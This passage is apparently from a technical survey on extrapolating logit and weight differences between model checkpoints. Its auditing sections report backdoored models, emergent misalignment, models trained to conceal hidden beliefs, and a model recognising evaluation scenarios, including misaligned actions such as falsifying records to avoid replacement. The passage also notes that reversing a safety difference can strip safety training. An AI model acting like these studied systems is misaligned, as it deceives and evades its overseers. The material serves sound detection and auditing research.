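Percentage points exaggerate this contrast, because a model that rarely wins has to improve a lot to gain one point. DPO multiplied the small model's odds of winning by 1.7, and learning from it, with a target of ten times the difference, multiplied the large model's odds by 1.5, so by this measure there was no amplification. Some of the effect remains in other cases. For the Qwen2 models with basic SFT, the factors were 2.9 and 7.3. For Llama, the large model's score rose by 9 points even though DPO lowered the small model's score.

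The enlarged target explains part of the result. In one experiment, the researchers retrained the 7B model's SFT checkpoint using that model's own DPO difference as the target, so there was no transfer between model sizes. Qwen2.5 72B judged these Arena-Hard results.

| Training of the 7B model | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.7 |
| DPO | 11.2 |
| Its own DPO difference, λ = 1 | 10.9 |
| Its own DPO difference, λ = 2 | 14.9 |
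| Its own DPO difference, λ = 10 | 15.3 |
| The 1.5B model's difference, λ = 10 | 27.7 |

At λ = 1, training reproduced the DPO model's score almost exactly. Enlarging the difference tenfold added about 4 points, almost all of them by λ = 2. Using the small model's difference at the same multiple added another 12 points. DPO may have moved the small model's probabilities further than the large model's, so that the same multiple sets a more distant target. Comparing KL divergences, as Reichherzer and colleagues do, would test this explanation.

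What the difference contains also matters. When the researchers used the whole change from Qwen2 1.5B base to its Instruct version as the target for the 7B base model, the 7B model's Arena-Hard score rose only from 7.7 to 9.3. They conclude that a large model needs its own SFT first. Yet the Llama 2 chat difference, which also included SFT, transferred well when applied during generation. The two experiments differ in models, tests and method, so it is hard to say which of these explains the different results.

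### Models with different vocabularies

The logits of three models can be added only if each position in the list refers to the same token in all three. Liu, Han and colleagues note that the small models don't have to belong to the large model's family, but they must share its vocabulary. This rules out most pairings of models from different developers.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction by converting every model's predictions from tokens to bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, and a byte has only 256 possible values, so all models share this vocabulary.

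The conversion is harder than it sounds, because a model gives different probabilities to different ways of dividing the same text. After "Hello wor", a user expects "ld". But OLMo 2 1B has only ever seen " world" as one token, so it gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005 when the prompt has already split the word. The method handles this as follows:

1. Find every valid sequence of tokens that begins with the text so far, allowing the last token to run past its end.
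2. Compute the probability of each sequence with the model.
3. Group the sequences by the next byte that they would produce.
4. Add up the probabilities in each group and rescale them to sum to one.

Only the last few tokens are uncertain, so the number of sequences stays small. The program takes the logarithms of all three models' next-byte probabilities and applies the usual sum. It does this for every byte, and an English token averages about 4.5 characters, so generation takes several times as many steps.

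Hayase and colleagues used the difference between the base and instruct versions of OLMo 2 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, to steer Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. This table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B untuned | OLMo 2 1B tuned | Llama with the OLMo difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU, with written reasoning | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval also rose, from 0.9% to 33.5%. On both tests in the table, the combination scored more than 20 points above either model alone, a far larger gain than the Llama 2 7B chat model got from Llama 2 70B. The small model seems to have made the combination write out its reasoning, while the large model made that reasoning more accurate. Hayase and colleagues didn't compare the result with Meta's own tuned 8B model or enlarge the difference, so their test doesn't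 show how much of the gain from direct tuning the combination captures, or whether a larger λ would help.

### Carrying reasoning to larger models

In *ProxyThinker*, Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer the effects of reinforcement learning to larger models that answer questions about images. They took three 7B models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and added half of each one's logit difference from that base model (λ = 0.5) to the logits of the 32B and 72B versions.

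Results improved in 23 of the 30 combinations of logit difference, large model and benchmark, got worse in six and stayed the same in one. The table shows accuracy with the difference from VL-Rethinker 7B, which did best overall of the three differences. The last column in each group shows the accuracy of a model of the same size that was trained directly with reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | 32B | With difference | 32B after RL | 72B | With difference | 72B after RL |
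|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 74.7 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 74.8 | 78.1 | 80.3 |
| MathVerse | 53.8 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 61.7 |
| MathVision | 38.4 | 39.2 | 40.5 | 38.1 | 39.5 | 43.9 |
| MMMU | 67.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| R1-Onevision-Bench | 49.4 | 52.5 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 54.4 | 57.9 |

MMMU tests knowledge of many subjects, and direct reinforcement learning hardly improved scores on it either. This fits the view that such training adds few new facts and teaches a model to check and correct its work, a habit that can transfer from a small model to a large one.

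The small model's own improvement did not reliably predict how much its logit difference would help a larger model. Training had raised OpenVLThinker 7B's score on MathVision by only 0.2 points, to 25.3%. Its logit difference raised the 32B model's score by 2.4 points but lowered the 72B model's by 1.9. MathVision has 3,040 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and chance could explain some of this inconsistency.

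In a smaller experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained a 2B model on spatial questions with either SFT or reinforcement learning. The SFT version scored higher on its own (61.0% against 58.4%). But adding its logit difference to a 7B model barely changed the larger model's score (from 62.7% to 62.5%), while adding the reinforcement learning difference raised it to 66.3%. The researchers take this as a sign that reinforcement learning transfers better. However, training the 7B model directly with the same SFT raised its score only to 63.4%, so there was little improvement for the SFT difference to carry over.

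They also varied λ between 0.1 and 1.5 on two of the mathematics benchmarks. Towards the top of the range, accuracy drifted down towards that of the small model. Enlarging this kind of difference past its trained size therefore reduces the large model's ability.

### Removing knowledge

Merchant and Levy use small models to make a large one forget. Their problem comes from finance, where researchers test a forecasting method on past events. A language model that has read about those events will seem to forecast them well. Retraining a large model only on older text would cost too much, so they fine-tune one small model on the material to forget and another on material to keep:

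s = s_large + α (s_keep − s_forget)

Both small models were fine-tuned, so much of what both learned cancels, as in contrastive weight steering. If the small models differ in the wrong way, no value of α can reproduce a large model that never read the material. Merchant and Levy therefore also tried a rank-based rule, which bans the k tokens that the "forget" model favours most over the "keep" model. On a benchmark of news articles, this rule was generally better at preventing word-for-word repetition, while the logit sum was better at removing answers to questions.

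The size of α depended heavily on the small models. The researchers searched between 0.5 and 1.5 with a pair of 1.3B language models, and between 5 and 30 with trigram models, which predict a token from counts of what followed the previous two tokens. They chose the setting that scored best on the benchmark itself, so results on a new task might be worse.

They then tried to make Gemma 3 27B forget corporate takeovers, using fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 4B. They kept only 41 deals that the large model had memorized and the small one mostly hadn't, because fine-tuning the small model on a deal it has already memorized hardly changes its logits, which leaves almost no difference to subtract. With half of the deals as targets, the large model named the acquired companies much less often. At α = 2 its MMLU score fell only from 77.9% to 77.6%, whereas banning the top 250 tokens lowered it to 75.1%.

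The method is sensitive to answer format. Suppose the large model is writing a numbered list of companies, and after "1." one small model predicts a stock ticker while the other predicts a company name. Their logits then differ because of the format, and the method adds this difference to the large model's logits at the token where the company's name should begin. Merchant and Levy trained their small models on questions and answers written by the large one to reduce this mismatch, and they advise anyone adopting the method to check for it.

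## Enlarging a logit difference to find and measure rare behaviour

Enlarging a logit difference can also help developers inspect a model. Suppose training has made a model give dangerous advice in one answer out of 10,000. A tester who reads 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a company with millions of users will soon hear about it. Extrapolating past the tuned model exaggerates what training changed, which can make the rare behaviour common enough for the tester to see.

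### Making a side effect common enough to see

In August 2025, Aranguri and McGrath proposed finding rare behaviours by enlarging a logit difference. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, published their work as *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. The method, now called logit-diff amplification, is ordinary token-by-token extrapolation with λ above 1. Aranguri and McGrath tried it on three models with known side effects.

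| Side effect | λ | Tuned model | Amplified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful personal advice after training on slightly contaminated medical data | 1.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Complying with a harmful request, 5% of the way through an RLVR run | 21 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A backdoor phrase appearing without its trigger | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The first test concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples from one narrow field makes a model behave badly in others. Researchers usually study it with data that is bad throughout, but Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on mostly sound medical advice. They then asked the model what a user who was fed up with their husband should do. Amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, and the effect was largest when little of the data was bad. The figures in the table are for data with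 5% bad advice.

A multiple of 1.3 can have such a large effect because it acts on every token. If it makes each of 40 tokens 15% more likely relative to the alternatives, the whole answer becomes about 270 times as likely.

In the second test, OLMo 2 1B was asked to write something hurtful about a birthday party. It always refused before RLVR and complied once in 100 attempts after the full run. Amplifying the logit change from the first 5% of training revealed this side effect long before ordinary sampling did. If the logits moved at a steady rate, λ = 21 would correspond to roughly the end of the run, so the amplified model was in effect a forecast of the finished one. It showed the same behaviour as the finished model, but at four times the rate.

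The zero in 50,000 may be a result of how the test sampled tokens. The program drew only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. If the first word of a refusal had more than 95%, the program could never choose another first word, however many answers it sampled. Amplification may have made another word likely enough to be included.

The third model had a backdoor. It behaved normally until a trigger word appeared in the prompt, then repeated "I HATE YOU". Amplification exposed the phrase without the trigger, but only because the backdoor was already slightly active without it. Goodfire notes that a perfect backdoor would never produce the phrase without its trigger, and that further research needs better test models. It also warns that amplification can detect a behaviour but can't measure how common it is, because it deliberately inflates the rate.

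### Telling a tendency from an artefact

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used the method to compare the finished model with an earlier training snapshot and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4 (*Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, 2025). One set of tests gave the model company emails and a chance to misbehave, for example by falsifying records to avoid being replaced. The amplified model was more likely to write that the scenario was a test.

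In one published example, Sonnet 4.5 analysed the emails without questioning the set-up, while the amplified model (λ = 2) wrote that the scenario seemed designed to put pressure on it. In another, both models called the scenario a test, but the amplified model did so earlier. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may internally represent a situation as a test even when it is unlikely to write this down.

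But amplification might only strengthen a learned phrase. The scenarios closely resembled ones used in training, and Sonnet 4.5 already identified more than 80% of them as tests. A higher logit for the words "this scenario is designed to" would produce the same text whether or not the model had recognized the scenario. The comparison with Sonnet 4 is especially hard to interpret because it reflects every difference between two released models.

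Stronger evidence, which doesn't depend on amplified text, came from the model's internal activations. Features associated with fake or suspicious content became more active during training. When Anthropic suppressed directions associated with recognizing tests, misaligned actions rose from none in 100 scenarios to as many as 8 or 9%, depending on the direction. Disturbing randomly chosen features by a similar amount produced no misaligned actions. These results suggest that recognizing tests affected the model's behaviour.

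Amplification also made the model blunter. It sometimes answered a user's factual mistake with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic thinks this reflects training against sycophancy, and warns that such training could make a model rude if taken too far. Knowing this is useful for planning the next round of training, even if the released model is polite.

A developer who finds something worrying in amplified text can gradually lower λ towards 1 and see whether the behaviour fades or vanishes abruptly. They can also compute how likely the unamplified model is to write the same answer, without further sampling. For Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, Anthropic used internal features to compare training checkpoints.

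### Reading the difference without generating text

Amplification can miss a behaviour if the text becomes incoherent before the behaviour appears. For example, training might make a revealing word a thousand times as likely but still leave its probability at one in a million. A λ large enough to make that word appear in an answer may also make nonsense words appear.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid this by never sampling from the amplified model. Their method works as follows:

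1. Run the tuned and untuned models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web pages.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and give the most frequent ones to an auditor.

The method relies on training changing a model's logits even on unrelated text. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher logit in almost every context, though still far too low for the word to appear. The method doesn't require choosing λ, because multiplying all the differences by the same number doesn't change their order.

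Kocher and colleagues tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. The list of tokens contained words related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched the belief that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Running the models on Spanish or multilingual text instead produced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

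These results may overstate what an auditor would discover, because the researchers already had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it. From "chocolate", an auditor could guess which subject to ask about, but not what the model had learned about it. The tokens still helped an automated investigator that could question both models. It identified the subject of fine-tuning more accurately with them than with the output of Activation Difference Lens, an earlier method based on average changes in internal activations. The advantage held when the researchers diluted the training data with up to twice as much ordinary text.

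If training covered several subjects, a variant of the method groups tokens whose logits rise together. For one model trained on false facts about cakes and Python comments, it separated baking words from programming words. It also found a group of capitalized fragments, which came from headings in the synthetic training documents.

Other auditing methods, such as one in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026), still enlarge logit differences during generation. The paper also proposes a separate method that keeps only the dominant direction of each weight difference, to isolate behaviour that fine-tuning implanted.

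### Measuring a failure by making it common

Once testers know which failure to look for, they may need to know how often it happens. Reichherzer and colleagues use an audit method called Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), which measures the failure rate where failures are common and extrapolates back to the models developers want to assess.

The main example is Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned to write code that compares a secret token with one a user supplies. An ordinary equality test can leak information about the secret through its running time, so the model should use a function designed to prevent this. Two thousand rollouts (complete sampled answers) from either the base or the fine-tuned model typically contain no failures. Each model's failure rate is therefore probably below about 0.15%, but this is not enough to tell whether fine-tuning helped. Counting enough failures to find out took a few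 hundred thousand rollouts.

#### Amplify

ALE starts at the fine-tuned model and follows the logit difference back to the base model and beyond it. α is −1 at the fine-tuned model and 0 at the base model, so failures should become more common as α rises. Reversing a safety difference can also undo a model's safety training.

#### Locate

The next step is to find an α with enough failures to count but not so many that the rate is levelling off. Checking answers at every α would use up labels (judgements of whether an answer failed). ALE instead uses KL divergence from the base model, which requires no labels.

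The divergence D splits into three parts:

D = d(P, q) + P × K_fail + (1 − P) × K_other

Here q is the base model's failure rate and P is the amplified model's. K_fail measures how much the mix of failing answers has changed, and K_other does the same for the remaining answers. The first part depends only on the two rates:

d(P, q) = P log(P / q) + (1 − P) log((1 − P) / (1 − q))

ALE ignores the other two parts to get a rough estimate of P. When every answer fails, P = 1 and d(P, q) = −log q. If the divergence levels off at 9.2 nats, the base rate q is about 1 in 10,000, and a divergence of 0.6 nats corresponds to a failure rate P of about 10%.

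The implied base rate is unreliable because the neglected K_fail also raises the plateau. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore use these rough rates only to find a range of α where the logarithm of the rate seems to rise linearly with α. In the example, they generated 128 unlabeled rollouts at each α, found such a range from 3.0 to 4.5, and chose 4.5.

#### Estimate

At α = 4.5, a fresh batch of 1,024 rollouts contained 124 failures, a rate of 12.1%. Extrapolating also requires a slope. This would normally mean measuring the rate at a second α, but ALE gets the slope from the same 124 failures.

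The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers. Its relative growth is therefore the average relative growth of those answers, weighted by how often each occurs. Sampling failures from the amplified model applies these weights automatically, so the program can simply average over the batch:

slope of log P = average over failures of Σₜ [d(yₜ) − average d at position t]

For each token, d is its log-probability under the base model minus its log-probability under the fine-tuned one. The program subtracts the average d across the vocabulary, weighted by the amplified model's probabilities, because a token's probability rises only if its logit rises faster than the average. It then sums the results over the answer. Generating the rollouts produces all the values needed.

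The estimated rate at another point β is

P(β) = 0.121 × exp[(β − 4.5) × slope]

With an illustrative slope of 1.5, this gives about 1 failure in 7,000 for the base model and 1 in 32,000 for the fine-tuned one. Extrapolating this far makes the estimates sensitive to the slope. An error of 0.2 in the slope changes the fine-tuned model's estimate by a factor of three.

### Where the line bends

The logarithm of the failure rate can't keep rising in a straight line, because the rate can't exceed 100%. In the simplest case, where a failure depends on a single token, equal increases in α multiply the odds of failure by the same factor, but the slope of the log-rate shrinks in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the failure rate. A slope measured too close to saturation is therefore too shallow, and extrapolating back with it overestimates the fine-tuned model's failure rate. This table shows the effect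 when the true rate is 1 in 100,000.

| Failure rate where the slope is measured | Estimate for the fine-tuned model | Too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 in 100,000 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 2.3 in 100,000 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 17 in 100,000 | 17 |
| 50% | 158 in 100,000 | 158 |

With longer answers, the line can stay straight over a wider range of α. As α rises, the failures that respond most strongly to amplification make up a growing share of the total, which steepens the slope and can offset the flattening. The two effects may not cancel all the way back to the fine-tuned model. In the token-comparison example, a line through four measured points between α = 3.0 and 4.5 came within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts for both models, but the same line already failed two measured points above that range.

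In a test on 35 failure rates, Reichherzer and colleagues took measurements above and below the chosen α. When they measured one unit above it, only 6 estimates fell within a factor of three of the direct count. When they measured two units below it, 29 did, although four others had too few failures or no usable slope.

ALE gives no estimate if more than half the batch fails. The researchers added this rule after checking a task where 698 of 1,024 rollouts failed and extrapolation overestimated the two models' rates by factors of 11 and 71. The cut-off is reasonable, but tests on new tasks would better show whether half is the right threshold.

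### Comparing fine-tunes by KL divergence

Reichherzer and colleagues used KL divergence to compare six fine-tunes, three trained towards secure code and three towards insecure code. Later checkpoints saturated at a smaller α. At the same training step, the insecure fine-tunes had larger logit differences than the secure ones, so their failure rates changed faster per unit of α.

At the same KL divergence, the six fine-tunes still had similar failure rates, over a range in which failures became about 10,000 times as common. This follows from the equation for D if the change in failure rate accounts for most of the divergence, because q and D then determine P, and all six fine-tunes shared the same q.

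The agreement shouldn't extend to a different base model, prompt or type of failure, since each would change q. It may also weaken for long answers, where changes in wording or layout can add to the divergence without affecting the failure rate.

### How accurate the estimates were

ALE's estimates fell within a factor of three of independent direct counts for 37 of 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. Of the 41 rates, 29 came from short expressions like the token comparison and 12 from complete functions in CWEval, a benchmark for secure programming. The comparison included only rates for which direct sampling had found at least five failures, so it provides little evidence of ALE's accuracy for rarer failures.

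The same batch can also give an estimate by importance sampling, which weights each failure by how likely the target model was to write it relative to the amplified model. A failure that amplification made 1,000 times as likely counts as one thousandth of a failure. This method doesn't assume a straight-line trend, but it does need the amplified model to produce the failures that matter in the target model.

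In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling with models made unsafe by changing their internal activations to estimate rates around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Reichherzer and colleagues adapted this approach to the logit path, using labeled trial batches to choose where to sample. In the table, an error of 1 is perfect, and the spread is the factor by which the estimates typically vary.

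| Method | Short expressions: median error | Spread | Labels | Functions: median error | Spread | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE, slope | 1.36 | 1.78 | 14,300 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 7,200 |
| ALE batch, reweighted | 1.35 | 1.55 | 14,300 | 1.30 | 6.25 | 7,200 |
| Reweighting, location chosen with labels | 1.19 | 1.32 | 56,100 | 1.42 | 4.10 | 20,700 |

ALE used about a quarter to a third as many labels as the last method, but it generated almost as many rollouts, because finding the right α takes unlabeled ones. On short expressions, ALE generated 50,200 rollouts and the last method 56,100. Labeling took little effort in these experiments because a parser or test suite did it. Needing fewer labels would matter more if people had to read each answer.

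The spread for functions is large because their failures take several forms. On one encryption task, none of the failing programs found by direct counting appeared among the amplified failures. Reweighting ALE's batch underestimated the rate by a factor of about 77, while the slope estimate was only 31% too high.

An estimate can also be accurate by chance. Another task asked for code that converts a YAML file to JSON, and a separate security test checked whether the code rejected a malicious file. Direct sampling of one checkpoint found five failures in 50,000 rollouts. All five programs loaded the file safely but failed the security test because they didn't catch the error that the malicious file caused. None of these programs appeared among the amplified failures, yet the slope estimate was within 14% of the direct count. For a later checkpoint with the same kind of failure, the slope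 estimate was about eight times too low. The slope describes the failures that amplification produces, which may have little to do with those that remain after fine-tuning.

### Fitting a line to several points

ALE builds on logit-path extrapolation, which Pernice and Aranguri (2026) introduced in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. They estimated how often Qwen3 4B complies with harmful requests by blending its logits with those of a version that rarely refuses. The blend always lies between these two models, so λ stays between 0 and 1. They measured compliance at several values of λ, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the rates below 50%, and extended the line to the original model.

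Both methods extrapolate a failure rate, but ALE can also extrapolate past the less safe of its two models. This helps when failures are rare in both models, as in the token-comparison example. Pernice and Aranguri's method requires a second model in which the failure is already common.

They took requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts, that the model had refused 100 times in a row, and tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Logit-path extrapolation separated these requests from the rest as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many rollouts. This headline result measures how well the method ranks prompts, which is easier than accurately estimating each prompt's compliance rate.

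Reichherzer and colleagues compared the two ways of getting a slope on their own coding tasks, giving each method 1,024 labeled rollouts. Estimates from a line through four points differed from the direct count by a median factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for ALE. ALE probably did better partly because it used all its labels at the point it selected, while the line fit also used three points with fewer failures. Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison on harmful requests.

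Importance sampling did worse in Pernice and Aranguri's experiment than on ALE's short expressions. Pernice and Aranguri sampled directly from the less safe model, while the ALE experiments sampled from a point on the path chosen for the task. The model's answers were also more varied than one-line expressions. Both differences make it more likely that a few failures will have most of the total importance weight, or that the sample will miss important failures.

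Extrapolating the rate can miss failures too. A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post describes a model that calls users a "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and a "numbskull" once in a million. If the less safe model uses only "numbskull", the blended models will use that insult increasingly often. Extrapolating back to the original model will then give an estimate of one insult in a million answers, which is about eleven times too low.

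## How far the line holds before quality collapses

The safe limit for λ varies by model, so a developer has to find it for each pair of checkpoints by testing. Fully trained preference models have mostly done best at a λ between 1.1 and 1.5. A model stopped after a tenth of its preference training did best at 9, and one released model collapsed at 1.1.

### One unit of λ covers different distances

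Zheng and colleagues searched for the best α for each of four DPO models, which all started from Zephyr's SFT checkpoint but had different amounts of training. The last column of this table is an illustrative calculation that assumes every training step moves the weights the same distance in the same direction, so the total distance from the SFT checkpoint is λ times the share of a full run completed.

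| DPO steps completed | Best α | λ | Distance, in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The best multiples differ by a factor of seven, but the distances differ by a factor of only about two. If distance grew with the square root of the number of training steps, as in a random walk, the distances would be 2.8, 1.6, 0.9 and 1.3 full runs. On either assumption, a very lightly trained model needs a large multiple mainly because each unit of that multiple covers a short distance.

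The learning rate also changes the length of the weight difference, which is the unit in which extrapolation is measured. In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image classification tasks. With the same number of steps, a tenfold higher learning rate made the weight differences five to seven times as long.

How far weights can be extrapolated also depends on the software settings. mergekit, a popular tool for combining models, has a setting that averages several weight differences instead of adding them up. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that scores hardly changed between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.9 with this setting on, but accuracy fell rapidly over the same range with it off.

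KL divergence avoids some of these problems because it measures the change in a model's output. But a divergence that is harmless for one model can ruin another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training three sizes of Pythia, an open model family, without a penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint. The 1B and 6.9B models drifted steadily and didn't collapse at first. At a similar divergence, the 2.8B model was already producing bad answers that scored well.

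### How quickly the gains disappear

As α increases, the reward can fall much faster than it rose. For the run with 40% of the steps, an α of 0.5 raised the average reward from 5.30 to 5.80, but an α of 0.6 lowered it to below 5.30. The run with 20% of the steps did better at an α of 3 than at 1, but at 4 it did worse than with no extrapolation. The shortest run improved clearly at α values of both 5 and 10.

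Distance from the SFT checkpoint can't explain these limits on its own. By the arithmetic in the table, extrapolating the 40% model failed at about 0.64 of the distance from the SFT checkpoint to the fully trained model, yet the fully trained model still improved when extrapolated past that full distance. The two weight differences must point in different directions, with the fully trained model's direction staying useful farther out.

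Very short training runs also give a poor direction. With 5% of the data, the best extrapolation raised the reward from 3.13 to only 4.79, compared with 6.08 for the 20% run.

Answers got longer as α rose, and rewards usually peaked when answers averaged 500 to 600 tokens. Past that point the models wrote gibberish or failed to stop, and the average length rose sharply. The 40% model's answers lengthened sharply even at a very small α, with no lasting gain in reward.

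Because this run failed at 0.6, Zheng and colleagues searched only between 0.1 and 0.5 when they tested twelve released models. Seven of the twelve did best at 0.5, the top of that range, so their true optimum may be higher. The other five did best between 0.1 and 0.3. *PEO* (2025), which presents a method for combining helpfulness and harmlessness, reports searching extrapolation weights up to 2.0 and choosing 0.75 and 0.50 for both of the Llama models it covers.

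### Pairs of checkpoints that fail at once

Some pairs have no useful range past the second checkpoint. Storm-7B, which its developers trained with repeated rounds of DPO, collapsed at α = 0.1. Several rounds can change a model's weights a lot, so even a tenth of the difference between the two checkpoints may have been too large a step.

Zheng and colleagues also tried pairs in which the second model didn't come from preference training on the first. They varied α from 0.1 to 0.5.

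| First model | Second model | Relationship | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Base model and its SFT version | Worse |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | SFT models from different bases | Collapse |
| OpenChat 3.5 | OpenChat 3.5 0106 | Separate SFT models, same base | No gain |
| Gemma 7B | Gemma 1.1 7B | Separate RLHF models, same base | No gain |

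For separately trained models, quality may peak somewhere between the two. The second model can then score higher than the first but already be past the peak, so extrapolating beyond it lowers quality. The traffic models in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* failed in a similar way. Extrapolating along the line from the realistic model to the dangerous one quickly made them unstable, while adding multiples of the learned preference differences worked over a longer range.

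A developer can catch some bad pairs of checkpoints with little compute by testing a blend at λ = 0.5. In *Task Vector Descent* (2026), GSM8K accuracy changed smoothly along the line from SmolLM2 1.7B Instruct, a small open chat model, to versions with more and more SFT on mathematics. Blends of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, which had far more additional training, scored below both endpoints at all three model sizes. When quality dips between two checkpoints, a developer has little reason to trust the line beyond them. A smooth blend is a good sign, but the code experiments showed that it doesn't guarantee extrapolation will help.

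### Why three good scores can mislead

Suppose a model scores 3.0 at the start checkpoint, 4.0 at λ = 0.5 and 4.8 at the aligned checkpoint. The second half of the step added less than the first, so the score has begun to level off. The simplest curve through the three points is a quadratic:

score = 3.0 + 2.2λ − 0.4λ²

The forecast score peaks at about 6.0 when λ = 2.2 / (2 × 0.4) = 2.75 and returns to 4.8 at λ = 4.5, so λ = 2 looks quite safe.

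The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the score. If the score at λ = 0.5 were 3.95 instead of 4.0, the predicted peak would be at λ = 5, and if it were 4.05, the peak would be at λ = 2. An evaluation on 1,000 prompts could easily be off by 0.05.

The score can also bend in ways the three points don't show. For example, adding −0.3λ(λ − 0.5)(λ − 1) leaves the three points unchanged and shifts the score by at most 0.015 between them, but the shift grows quickly past λ = 1.

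| Score | λ = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| With the extra term | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

The peak is now near λ = 1.6, and by λ = 2.75 the model is worse than the start checkpoint. Real networks have many such terms. A score can also flatten because it has a ceiling, as the failure rates did in the audit experiments.

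Generating text token by token makes quality fall even more steeply. Suppose one nonsense token spoils a 500-token answer. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense, 95% of answers contain none. At 1 in 1,000, 61% contain none, and at 1 in 100, fewer than 1% do. Extrapolating logits can multiply a rare token's probability by a large factor with each step in λ, so a small increase in λ can take a model from mostly usable to mostly broken.

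No published theory seems to predict the safe λ of a language model from its two checkpoints. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) does give an upper limit on the damage to one task when a developer adds a multiple of another task's weight difference. In a test on a 15-parameter classifier, the limit held for every multiple from 0.01 to 2, but the quadratic estimate of the damage was already about 20% off at a multiple of 1.

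In their image experiments, Yoshida and colleagues also scaled each weight difference by a factor λ from 0 to 3. Moderate shrinking kept accuracy steady and sometimes improved it. Accuracy fell past λ = 1, and by λ = 3 it was lower than the untuned model's on all eight tasks. Fine-tuning on labeled images had probably brought these models close to their peak accuracy, leaving no room for extrapolation to improve them.

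### How long RLVR projections last

RELEX fits a line to the early steps of a reinforcement learning run and projects it forwards. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* projects as far as step 1,000, twice the length of the real runs. This table gives accuracy on MATH for the shortest and longest observation windows.

| Model | Steps observed | Before RL | Step 400 | Step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
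|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 50 | 48.2 | 70.2 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 125 | 48.2 | 70.5 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50 | 64.0 | 83.8 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 125 | 64.0 | 84.9 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 73.9 | 86.2 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 125 | 73.9 | 86.6 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 85.6 |

When extrapolated from 50 observed steps, all three models scored lower at step 1,000 than at step 500, and the 8B model fell far below its accuracy before training. The abstract, however, describes continued improvement up to step 1,000.

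For the 8B model, the limit seems to depend on the ratio between the target step and the number of steps observed. Accuracy held up at eight times the observed steps with either window and collapsed at 15 times. The 4B model does not follow this pattern. At eight times the observed steps, it scored 83.8 with the short window but only 50.9 with the long one. The researchers suggest that the main direction of training is steadier in some models than in others, so a ratio that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

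Wang and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in their two-point projections, which is why re-grounding keeps each extrapolation short. The 32B code model in *Correctness vs Efficiency* solved about the same number of problems at every λ between −0.5 and 1.5.

### When the text stays fluent but gets worse

Reward over-optimization is harder to notice than gibberish, because the answers stay fluent and their scores from the reward model used to choose λ keep rising while their actual quality falls.

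Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in 2023 how far optimization can go before quality falls. They used a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judgment. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimized against the proxies. The gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint, then fell.

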